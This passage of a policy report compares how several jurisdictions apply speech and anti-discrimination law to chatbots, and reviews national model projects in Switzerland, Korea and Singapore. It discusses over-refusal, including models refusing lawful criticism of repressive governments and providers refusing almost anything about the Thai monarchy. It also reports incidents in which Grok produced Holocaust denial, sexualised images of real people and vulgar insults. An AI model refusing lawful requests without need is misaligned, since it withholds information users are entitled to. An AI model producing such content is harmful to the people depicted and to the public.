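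The Commission is still investigating. The case follows a scandal in late 2025 and early 2026, when users had Grok undress real people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle presents this as the easy case, because nobody disputes that sexual images of children are illegal, and doubts that the Commission could enforce the law on contested speech if it fails here. Her most convincing point is that if X may leave Grok out of its risk reports, it need not assess Holocaust denial by Grok either. But even a report that covers Grok might achieve little, since one of X's reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

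In *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025), the think tank The Future of Free Speech raises the opposite worry, that the DSA and the EU's AI Act will lead companies to restrict lawful political content because they face penalties for doing too little about systemic risk. Companies do have that incentive, since a regulator is more likely to notice a harmful answer than a needless refusal. However, the DSA names freedom of expression among the rights that platforms must consider, and the code of practice under the AI Act concentrates on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. The think tank's own tests also found that models refused fewer controversial requests in 2025 than in 2024, when the DSA was already in force. They might have refused fewer still without it, but the evidence so far does not show the increased restriction that the think tank predicts.

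France has gone furthest towards treating a model's words as a crime. It has punished Holocaust denial since 1990. In November 2025 Grok wrote in a public reply in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. On 3 February 2026 police searched X's Paris office in an investigation that covered Grok's Holocaust denial, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which relied on the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

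Musk did not appear for questioning in April. Investigating judges took over in May, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation, a step that comes before any trial. Musk had earlier called the inquiry "politically motivated". In late August, the deputy prosecutor who heads the Paris cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, in a forthcoming book described in Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

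Holocaust denial is only one part of this case, which began with alleged manipulation of X's algorithms and grew to include sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Reuters' account in May mentions the images but not the denial. A conviction on the other charges would not settle whether a company commits the French offence of Holocaust denial when its model writes the denial.

### The United States: few duties and an open question

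The US First Amendment restricts the government, so a company may train its model to refuse any request. The government may punish only a few narrow categories of speech, including incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, defamation, obscenity and child sexual abuse material. Holocaust denial and ridicule of a head of state are lawful. No federal agency tests a chatbot's opinions before release, and disputes usually reach a court only after someone claims harm. In 2025, for example, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement.

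Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. One argument for protection is that the output is the developer's expression, since the developer chooses the training data and writes the rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, questioned whether the same holds when a company leaves the judgment to an AI system. A developer sets general policies but cannot foresee most of the sentences its model will write.

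Another argument rests on the reader's constitutional right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has applied even to foreign propaganda sent by mail. This right, like the similar one in the Covenant, does not require a human speaker. Both arguments came up in a Florida suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the companion service Character.AI. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court had considered the question.

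Whether AI output is protected speech matters most when a state tries to regulate it. If it is protected, courts would almost certainly strike down a law that forbids chatbots to discuss a subject, and families who sue over harmful conversations would face a harder case. Without that protection, legislators would have more room for both safety rules and censorship. The reader's right to receive information seems the better basis for protecting political information, because a ban harms the person who wants to know, but it is a weaker defence for a product that encourages a child to self-harm.

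Government pressure can also change a model without any law requiring it. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt accuse the Trump administration of pressing broadcasters and universities to conform to approved viewpoints, and see similar tactics being used on AI companies.

### India, Thailand and Turkey: general laws applied to chatbots

India has no dedicated AI law. Its constitution protects free expression but allows "reasonable restrictions" on grounds including public order, decency and friendly relations with foreign states. The criminal code punishes promoting enmity between religious and other groups, and deliberately outraging religious feelings. Under the Information Technology Act, the government can order websites and platforms to block content. The Act also shields intermediaries from liability for what their users post if they obey lawful orders, but it is doubtful that a company counts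 as an intermediary for text its own model writes. In February 2026, the government cut the time platforms have to comply with a takedown order from 36 hours to three.

Officials can also influence models without issuing an order. In February 2024 Google's Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister said the answer broke Indian law. On 1 March the information technology ministry issued an advisory asking companies to get permission before releasing "unreliable" models. It dropped that request two weeks later, after an outcry. No court had found Gemini's answer illegal, and the advisory's legal force was doubtful, but Google, which has millions of users in India, had learned what the government wanted its model to avoid. A project that claims to follow Indian law should not treat such a request as law.

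Thailand's law defines the penalty much more clearly than the offence. Section 112 of the Criminal Code punishes anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, the queen, the heir or the regent with three to fifteen years in prison for each count. Any citizen can file a complaint. In January 2024 an appeal court sentenced a man to 50 years over Facebook posts. A person in Thailand who asks a chatbot for a satirical poem about the king and then shares it is most obviously at risk. The Computer Crime Act makes service providers liable if they knowingly cooperate in or consent to certain online offences, so a company that ignores a complaint could be liable too.

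No Thai rule specifies how often a model must refuse or which questions it must answer. The boundary between criticism and insult is also uncertain, and providers face no penalty for refusing too much, so their safest course is to refuse almost anything unfavourable about the monarchy. The UN Human Rights Committee has expressed concern about lèse-majesté laws.

Such laws may also affect answers outside the countries that made them. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, reports in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) that commercial models refuse to criticise repressive leaders and governments more than twice as often as they refuse to criticise others, even on servers mainly in the United States.

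Turkey punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison, and a separate 1951 law protects the memory of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder. In July 2025, when users provoked Grok on X, it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Atatürk and religious values in vulgar terms. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation, and on 9 July a court ordered about 50 posts blocked, the first such Turkish ban on an AI tool's output. The rest of Grok remained available. The current status of the investigation is unclear.

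In both Turkey and France, Grok had posted publicly from its own account, where anyone could see and report its words. X could withhold those posts in one country, as it does with posts by people. If Grok had written the same words in a private chat, the authorities might never have seen them, and there would have been no web page to block. Prosecutors therefore find it easiest to apply speech law to chatbots that post publicly. How much of that law applies to private answers, which are far more numerous, is mostly untested.

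### Ranking the rules

*That Violates My Policies* contains the best-known comparison of such laws. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues used international human rights law as the benchmark to score how well six jurisdictions' rules protect expression through generative AI. The United States scored 93.8 percent, the EU 91.3, Brazil 85.8, South Korea 70.0, India 58.5 and China 12.0. Specialists examined each jurisdiction's general protection of speech and its rules on AI, defamation, explicit content, hate speech, elections and copyright, along with measures that support expression, such as AI literacy programmes.

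The gap between China and everyone else is large enough that most disagreements about scoring would not erase it, but they could erase the 2.5-point gap between the United States and the EU. Germany can imprison people for an opinion that no American state can punish, but the US and EU scores are almost the same because a composite score can offset one severe restriction with good marks elsewhere. The EU's score also combines 27 different criminal codes. The ranking leaves out Thailand and Turkey, and it comes from an organisation that promotes free expression. A developer can use it to judge a country's general climate for speech, but not to find out which answers are illegal there.

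A second ranking scored eight models and their makers. The team answered 27 questions about each, worth up to 66 points in total, and invited the companies to comment. It also sent each model 64 requests for arguments or social media posts on lawful but controversial subjects. xAI's Grok 4 came first with 65.2 percent and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B last with 21.9 percent.

These scores mostly reflect company policy, because the requests accounted for only 16 of the 66 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 tied at 12.8 on the requests, although GPT-5 finished second overall and DeepSeek seventh. Mistral's model scored 15.2 on the requests but came sixth overall. The team tested the models through APIs, so the results may not reflect filters in the companies' consumer apps. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

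### Three requests in five jurisdictions

The table below shows how the rules apply to a hosted chatbot that serves the public in each country and whose answers others can read. It gives only the legal position, and a company may refuse any of these requests for its own reasons. It does not address whether the same rules apply to a developer that only releases weights.

| Jurisdiction | Deny the Holocaust | Mock Thailand's king | Describe Tiananmen in 1989 |
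|---|---|---|---|
| China | No model rule names it, but "ethnic hatred" and "false and harmful information" are listed risks, so a provider would probably have to refuse | No model rule names foreign monarchs; defamation is a listed risk | No model rule names it, but an account that harms the "national image" is a listed risk, so a provider will refuse or keep to the official version |
| Germany | A crime if public and likely to disturb the peace; explaining or refuting denial is lawful | Generally lawful as satire; Germany abolished its special offence of insulting foreign heads of state in 2018 | Lawful |
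| United States | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| India | No specific offence; the law on enmity between groups could apply | No lèse-majesté law, but the government can order blocking to protect friendly relations with foreign states | Lawful, subject to the same blocking power |
| Thailand | No specific offence | A crime, with three to fifteen years in prison for each count | Lawful |

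## What counts as bias, and where legal standards conflict

Speech laws target particular statements, such as Holocaust denial. Bias laws are harder to compare because lawmakers use the same word for at least four faults. A lending model might reject women more often than men, which is an unequal outcome between groups. It might reject a woman because of her sex but accept a man with identical finances, which is unequal treatment of an individual. A chatbot might misrepresent facts, as Google's Gemini did in early 2024 when it drew America's eighteenth-century founders as people of several races. Or it might slant its answers towards one political camp. Correcting one fault can worsen another, so a ministry that orders an "unbiased" model also needs to tell its engineers which faults to prioritize.

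### Two hundred applicants

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 40 are qualified. A perfectly accurate model selects exactly the qualified applicants, so its selection rates are 60 percent and 40 percent, a ratio of 0.67. The four-fifths rule, part of the guidance on employee selection that US federal agencies issued in 1978, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, so the model fails this check even though it made no mistakes.

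The employer could instead select 50 people from each group. Even if the model ranks everyone correctly within each group, it now rejects 10 qualified people in A and accepts 10 unqualified people in B. Those 20 errors cut its accuracy to 90 percent. Reaching a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 causes fewer errors than reaching equality, because the employer can keep all 60 people from A and add eight from B.

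| Selection rule | From A | From B | Ratio | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every qualified applicant | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Fewest errors that reach 0.8 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 8 | 96% |
| Equal numbers | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 20 | 90% |

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and an employer that fails it has not necessarily broken the law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others has a "disparate impact". The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The employer can still lose if the applicants identify an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact and the employer refuses to adopt it.

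Title VII also prohibits "disparate treatment", which means treating people differently because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Since 1991 it has banned employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-off scores by group. If A and B are racial groups, an employer that lowers the cut-off score for B to reach 50 and 50 would probably break the law. The employer has to look for a better test or justify the one it has.

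The example also assumes that the employer knows who is qualified. A real model learns from records, which may be wrong. Suppose 50 people in each group are truly qualified, but past managers overrated 10 people in A and overlooked 10 in B, so the records show 60 and 40. A model that reproduces the records scores 100 percent against them but makes 20 mistakes about the applicants. Picking the best 50 from each group would avoid all 20.

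The ACLU (2026), a US civil liberties organisation, cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, likewise rejects the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate. Whether it does depends on how well the records measure what the employer wants to know.

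### What the US government will buy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. It concerns factual accuracy and political slant, not selection rates. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's blog post *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order bars agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

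The order requires language models to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. They must also be neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideological "dogma" is diversity, equity and inclusion.

The White House budget office turned this into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Contracts for language models must include both conditions, but the memorandum sets no pass mark for meeting them. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report answers that break the conditions. Agencies can ask for more, such as system prompts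 or the results of bias tests, but should avoid demanding the weights.

The order's defenders can fairly argue that a buyer may specify what it buys. A civil servant who asks for a summary of the evidence on a drug needs the evidence, and private customers remain free to choose a model with any outlook. But the order names one set of ideas as dogma and gives no test for recognising others. One official might consider a firm statement about the causes of climate change truthful, while another might consider it partisan. Companies also tend to sell the same underlying model to government and private customers, so a condition on federal sales can affect everyone's answers. The exception for visible judgments reduces this pressure, since a vendor can keep a contested rule if it discloses the rule.

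### The FTC and "suppressed accuracy"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has proposed applying a similar idea to the whole market. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released on 1 July. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

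The proposal relies on an old rule, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains how the FTC extends this rule to model design. The FTC reasons that because companies sell AI systems as tools for solving problems, consumers expect a system to pursue the goal they give it and, unless told otherwise, to aim for accuracy. A company therefore misleads them if it deliberately steers answers towards some other goal without saying so. The FTC adds that people seldom check answers, citing one developer's finding that more than 90 percent of the time, consumers accept them without further fact-checking.

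The company's motive makes no difference, whether it wants to correct what it sees as historical injustices, calm public anger or comply with a state law. Ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because the technology is imperfect, do not count as steering. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*, the FTC also accepts that models balance accuracy against goals such as brevity, and that users may ask for fiction.

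A company can avoid liability through disclosure, but the notice has to be clear, prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough. Arnold & Porter's lawyers doubt whether announcing that a system's answers comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough either. They also warn that a business could face enforcement for fine-tuning someone else's model, even though it cannot control many of the model's features.

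Supporters have a reasonable starting point. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, treats the integrity of AI answers as a consumer protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical decisions. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5 and cites earlier FTC cases over false claims about what AI products could do.

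The difficulty arises when the FTC infers a promise from the product itself. The FTC can identify the lie when a company advertises a politically neutral chatbot and secretly trains it to favour one party, but a company that merely offers a general assistant has made no clear promise about how it will handle contested subjects. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how developers build models and what "accurate" means. Any post-training involves choosing among acceptable answers, and many questions have no single accurate answer.

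This raises constitutional objections. The ACLU argues that choosing what a model should say resembles the editorial judgment that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice*, and that the government may not use consumer law to rebalance opinion. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object to the government deciding what is true. The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is strongest where a company has made an express claim.

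Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the FTC's premise speculative and points out that all but one of its examples are hypothetical. He contrasts them with the Oversight Board's evidence on refusals to criticise repressive governments. The ten models the Board tested refused 34 percent of these requests on average, and 45 percent for China, compared with 14 percent for governments that permit criticism. The Board could not determine why. The cause would matter under the FTC's theory. A company would be deceiving American users if it trained its model to avoid criticising the Chinese government and hid this from them, but refusals the model learned from its training documents would not be deliberate steering.

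Even a final policy statement would have limited force. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes such statements as normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The FTC would still have to persuade a court in each case that the company had deceived consumers.

### Colorado's revised act

Colorado is the FTC's main example of a state that pushes companies towards deception. The FTC (2026) accused the state's Artificial Intelligence Act of coercing companies into changing their models' output to serve Colorado's "ideological objectives". The 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the act did not expressly require any ideological bias. The act never took effect. After businesses objected to its risk-management and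 impact-assessment duties, the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor approved in May.

The new act covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. In the hiring example, it would work as follows:

1. The developer tells the employer what the system is for, what kinds of data trained it, where it performs badly and how a person should review its results.
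2. The employer notifies applicants that it uses such a system.
3. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer explains the system's role in the decision.
4. The applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected and, where "commercially reasonable", ask a person with authority to overturn the decision to review it.

None of these duties sets a selection ratio or requires a developer to change an output. The FTC objects to the section on liability. If an employer's use of the system breaks Colorado's anti-discrimination law, a court divides the fault between employer and developer. A developer might quietly adjust its scores for fear of such a suit, and that fear has some basis. But the developer is liable only if the system materially influenced the decision and the employer used it as the developer intended, advertised or agreed. The FTC's description fits the broader 2024 act better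 than the law that replaced it.

A summary of the bill on Capitol Releases defends this as a balanced division of responsibility. Business groups remain unhappy. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce that the state's draft rules go beyond the statute and that its Department of Law has not provided a quantitative analysis of what compliance will cost businesses. People who wanted stronger protection object because the new act drops the general duty to assess systems for discrimination. An applicant can learn that a model influenced her rejection, but without that duty she may never learn that it rejected her group at a higher rate.

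The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce its notice and review duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI sued over the 2024 act. But in late November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still treated 1 January as the compliance date. Crenshaw quotes the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, but complains that it is not binding.

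### Bias duties in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act comes closer than Colorado's to requiring a developer to correct bias. It classifies systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, school admissions and public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires the provider of such a system to examine its data for biases that could harm people's safety or fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The provider must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and suit the place where the system will be used. A Polish employer's hiring tool could fail that requirement if its developer had trained it only on data about American workers' careers.

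Article 10 does not require a particular ratio. In the hiring example, the provider would have to find out whether the 60 and 40 reflect the applicants or the habits of past managers. If they reflect the applicants, the provider does not have to equalise them. EU equality law separately prohibits neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them as an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

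This approach addresses the source of the problem, since adjusting the final scores cannot reliably repair errors caused by faulty records. But the requirements are vague, so each provider has to decide what counts as "appropriate" or "sufficiently representative", and most providers of these systems also assess their own compliance. Providers may need to know applicants' ethnicity or health to find out whether a model disadvantages them, so the Act allows them to process such data under strict safeguards. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027 for systems of this kind.

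China's rule is about text. Article 4(2) of the Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI services to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, country, region, sex, age, occupation and health when they choose data, design algorithms and run the service. Testers using the national standard's questions could catch a chatbot that insults people from Henan, a province whose natives face prejudice elsewhere in China, but they would not detect a ratio of 0.67 in a hiring tool.

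The clause is unusually specific, and it usefully covers prejudice based on region and occupation, which American discrimination law mostly does not cover. But it protects groups from a chatbot's prejudice more reliably than it protects citizens' ability to learn about prejudice by the state, because China's other content rules require providers to avoid answers that harm the national image or undermine national unity. A model that truthfully described official discrimination against Uyghurs could pass the bias test and still break one of those rules.

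### Which conflicts are real

The dispute between the FTC and Colorado mostly does not affect general chatbots. Colorado's act excludes systems that answer questions or generate content, as long as nobody markets, configures or intends them for a covered decision and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act does not apply to them either. A company can therefore train a chatbot to answer questions about history accurately without breaking either law, and neither law requires it to draw the founders as people of several races.

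However, the exclusion depends on how the model is used. An employer that pasted 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asked for the best 100 would probably lose the exclusion, because it intends the chatbot for a hiring decision. A developer that had forbidden this use would have a good defence. Responsibility for a modified model is a separate problem.

In response to the FTC, the ACLU argues that discrimination by hiring and lending systems is conduct, not speech. Rejecting an applicant is an act, so a law against doing it unfairly does not force a model to produce false statements. Courts already apply discrimination law to such tools. In 2024, a federal court in California allowed a disparate-impact claim to proceed against Workday, brought by a man who blamed its screening software for his rejection from more than 100 jobs.

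The argument is right about the decision but incomplete about the score. A prediction that an applicant has a 70 percent chance of repaying a loan can be accurate or inaccurate, and a developer could distort it to avoid a lawsuit. Telling the bank that the scores were adjusted, and why, would remove most of the remaining conflict, and Colorado's documentation duties already favor such disclosure. State and federal law would conflict only if the state required the adjustment and the developer could not give adequate notice of it.

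A deeper disagreement concerns disparate impact itself. In August 2026 the FTC announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) explains that the agency will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who argues that liability without intent pushes businesses to make decisions by race. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said in 2024 that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under federal equal-credit law.

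Ferguson's worry is plausible, since a nervous employer might take the shortcut of selecting 50 from each group. Without disparate-impact claims, though, an applicant has little protection against a model that copies past managers' mistakes, because nobody may have intended to discriminate. The FTC acknowledges that its August policy does not preempt state or local law, and Consumer Finance Monitor notes that disparate-impact claims remain available under the Fair Housing Act. So a company that screens tenants can face private lawsuits over a disparity that the FTC no longer pursues.

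General chatbots face their own conflict when a true answer is unflattering to a group. Suppose a user asks which of China's ethnic groups has the lowest average income. The US purchasing order requires a truthful answer. A Chinese provider might train its model to decline, fearing that an assessor would mark a ranking of ethnic groups as discriminatory. Disclosing the reason for the refusal wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the user still wouldn't get the answer. A service-side filter wouldn't reliably help either, because China's standard tests unfiltered output. A company that wanted to sell in both markets might need two sets of weights.

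## Choosing how to build: from scratch, on foreign open weights, or through a localized service

A country can train a model from scratch, adapt a foreign open-weight model, or have a foreign company localize a hosted service. Training from scratch gives the country's engineers the most control because they choose both the pretraining documents and the post-training examples, but it takes an enormous amount of computing power.

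By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. The largest version of Switzerland's Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One version of Singapore's SEA-LION started as a Chinese model with 32 billion parameters and was trained on another 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, which took about 1.9 × 10²² operations, or roughly 330 times fewer. The models differ in size, and the estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, but the difference explains why so many national projects start from someone else's weights. A country that uses a localized service needs no large training run of its own, but it pays for use and accepts the supplier's terms.

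### Switzerland: a model that outsiders can inspect

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, publishing the training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate versions of the model along with the weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it not in English. The developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. A Swiss official who dislikes an answer can search the training data for the documents that led to it, which nobody outside Meta or Alibaba can do for their Llama and Qwen models.

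For questions on which people's values differ, the team wrote its own standard and trained the model to follow it:

1. They drafted the Swiss AI Charter, 11 articles that draw on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus-building. Article 10, for example, requires that people always keep ultimate control over decisions.
2. They asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article.
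3. They had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B pick out the ideologically controversial prompts from a large set, then added more from two other collections. That gave them 72,698 controversial prompts and 380,537 others.
4. They collected answers to the controversial prompts from five Llama and Qwen models, some of them instructed to play a persona based on the charter. They added ten answers from Apertus itself.
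5. They gave Qwen3-32B the charter and had it rate each answer from 1 to 9.
6. They trained Apertus towards answers that compared well with its own ten attempts. An answer rated at least as high as eight of the ten earned a reward of 0.8.

On average, 97.3 percent of the residents who took a side agreed with the articles. Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values. It probably does, but most of the articles set out principles that few people anywhere would oppose, such as clear answers, courtesy and preventing harm. Without a comparison group in another country, the survey cannot show that they are particularly Swiss. People's approval of a principle also reveals little about how they would want a chatbot to handle a concrete case, as Yao and colleagues found in East Asia.

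The choice of judge is a bigger weakness, because a country can train every weight itself and still bring in another country's judgement through the grading. Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, helped decide which prompts counted as controversial and rated how well each answer followed Swiss values. Its sorting agreed with volunteers' labels 73 percent of the time, though the volunteers were unanimous on only 52 percent of items. To check the ratings, the team had Qwen3-32B make a good answer progressively worse, then tested whether it detected the decline. A judge can pass that test by detecting careless writing and might still mark down a frank answer about Tiananmen that a Swiss reader would rate highly. There is no sign here that Apertus absorbed Beijing's views, and the team published its methods, so a sceptic can repeat the rating with a different judge.

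Strict rules on data also lowered performance. In an experiment with the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Apertus, removing post-training data with restrictive licences cut the average score on 13 benchmarks by 5.8 percent. The score on one test of general knowledge fell by half, while the score for knowledge of Switzerland fell by only 1.9 percent.

Before post-training, the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model averaged 67.5 on six tests of language understanding, against 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. But some users called the finished chatbot "unusable" within weeks of its launch, according to *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). A year later, the model had passed four million downloads and was catching up with its rivals, but it remained weak at important tasks.

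The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out in July 2026. It can process images and audio, and it follows instructions better. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, project co-leader Imanol Schlag says the project does not aim to compete with the leading private models. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a Basel newsroom runs it on its own machines to search years of parliamentary transcripts. For work like this, knowing where the text goes and what the model was trained on can matter more than having the most capable model.

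### South Korea: how much foreign material is too much

South Korea set a harder goal when its government started a competition in June 2025 to build a national model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models, as Nam (2026) recounts in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government selected five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage.

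In January 2026 the teams and their critics disagreed about what counted as a Korean model. The head of another AI company accused one contestant, Upstage, of deriving its model from one by the Chinese company Zhipu. Upstage opened its training records to outside experts, and the accuser apologised. Another contestant, Naver Cloud, acknowledged that it had taken its vision encoder, which turns images into numbers that the language model can process, from Qwen. Naver argued that it had trained the language model itself. The science ministry allowed teams to use published designs but required them to train their own weights from the start, and it eliminated Naver.

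The ministry's rule makes sense as industrial policy, since a country that borrows components may never learn to make them. But it is a poor test of whose values a model carries. A borrowed encoder has little influence on how a model answers a written question about Korean history. Copying answers from a foreign chatbot or using a foreign model as a judge could influence the answer much more, and a team can do both while training every weight itself. Apertus, which used a Chinese model as a judge, would probably satisfy the Korean rule.

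The second evaluation, in August 2026, left three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry dropped the start-up Motif Technologies despite its strong benchmark results. Motif's model had scored 47 on an international index of model ability, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

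The scoring explains how this could happen. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, experts' judgement for 35 and users' judgement for 25 (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*, in Korean). The gap between first and fourth place was only 4.0 points on the benchmarks, 2.4 among the experts and 5.0 among the users, so a team that led the benchmarks could lose up to 7.4 points in the other two categories. None of the three categories separately tested Korean law or values, though users may well have rewarded answers that felt familiar.

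The three teams are now in a third evaluation, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027. Meanwhile, the government has changed its aims. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) describes a second programme, for more advanced models, which has 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) and is due to start in March 2027. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon says the original project will continue. Korea is spending heavily on it, and Bae says it should bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models that people use globally, which are free to download.

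That spending still trains engineers and provides a fallback if open-weight models are no longer available to download. But Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that anyone will choose the national model once a stronger Korean one exists, and he suggests concentrating the money. His argument is convincing if the aim is the best possible model, but a country that wants control over values only needs a model good enough that its citizens and officials will use it.

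### Singapore, India and Taiwan: borrowing the weights

Singapore began by training small models from scratch, then changed its approach. In December 2023 it launched a S$70 million (US$52 million) programme that included SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages (Computer Weekly, *Sea-Lion explained*). The programme also funds a second national model, MERaLiON, as the Singaporean minister Tan (2025) said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*. South Korea's new programme alone has about 67 times the budget of Singapore's.

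The state-funded developer, AI Singapore, now adapts other organisations' open-weight models. In November 2025 it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) presents as a move away from Meta. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore added 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, less than 0.3 percent of that amount. The resulting model ranked first on a Southeast Asian benchmark among open models with under 200 billion parameters. A small amount of local text can evidently greatly improve a capable model's command of local languages. It is much less certain that so little text can change what the model learned about politics and history from Alibaba's pretraining.

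AI Singapore uses other base models alongside Alibaba's. It built a version of SEA-LION on Google's Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, and in February 2026 it added *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT*, based on the Swiss model. Mark Pereira, its head of partnerships, calls this a "multi-architectural strategy" in GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. The strategy protects Singapore if one supplier stops releasing models. It also means that models with American, Chinese and Swiss pretraining share the SEA-LION name, though they could answer the same political question differently.

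AI Singapore used two Alibaba models to build a May 2026 version of SEA-LION. According to *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the document that accompanies the model, AI Singapore started with Qwen3.6-27B and distilled into it a much larger Qwen model's answers on Southeast Asian material. Any habits the smaller model picked up from the larger one therefore come from the same company as those it already had. The evaluation covers translation, toxicity and cultural knowledge, among other things, but includes no dedicated test for whether the model repeats a government's political line.

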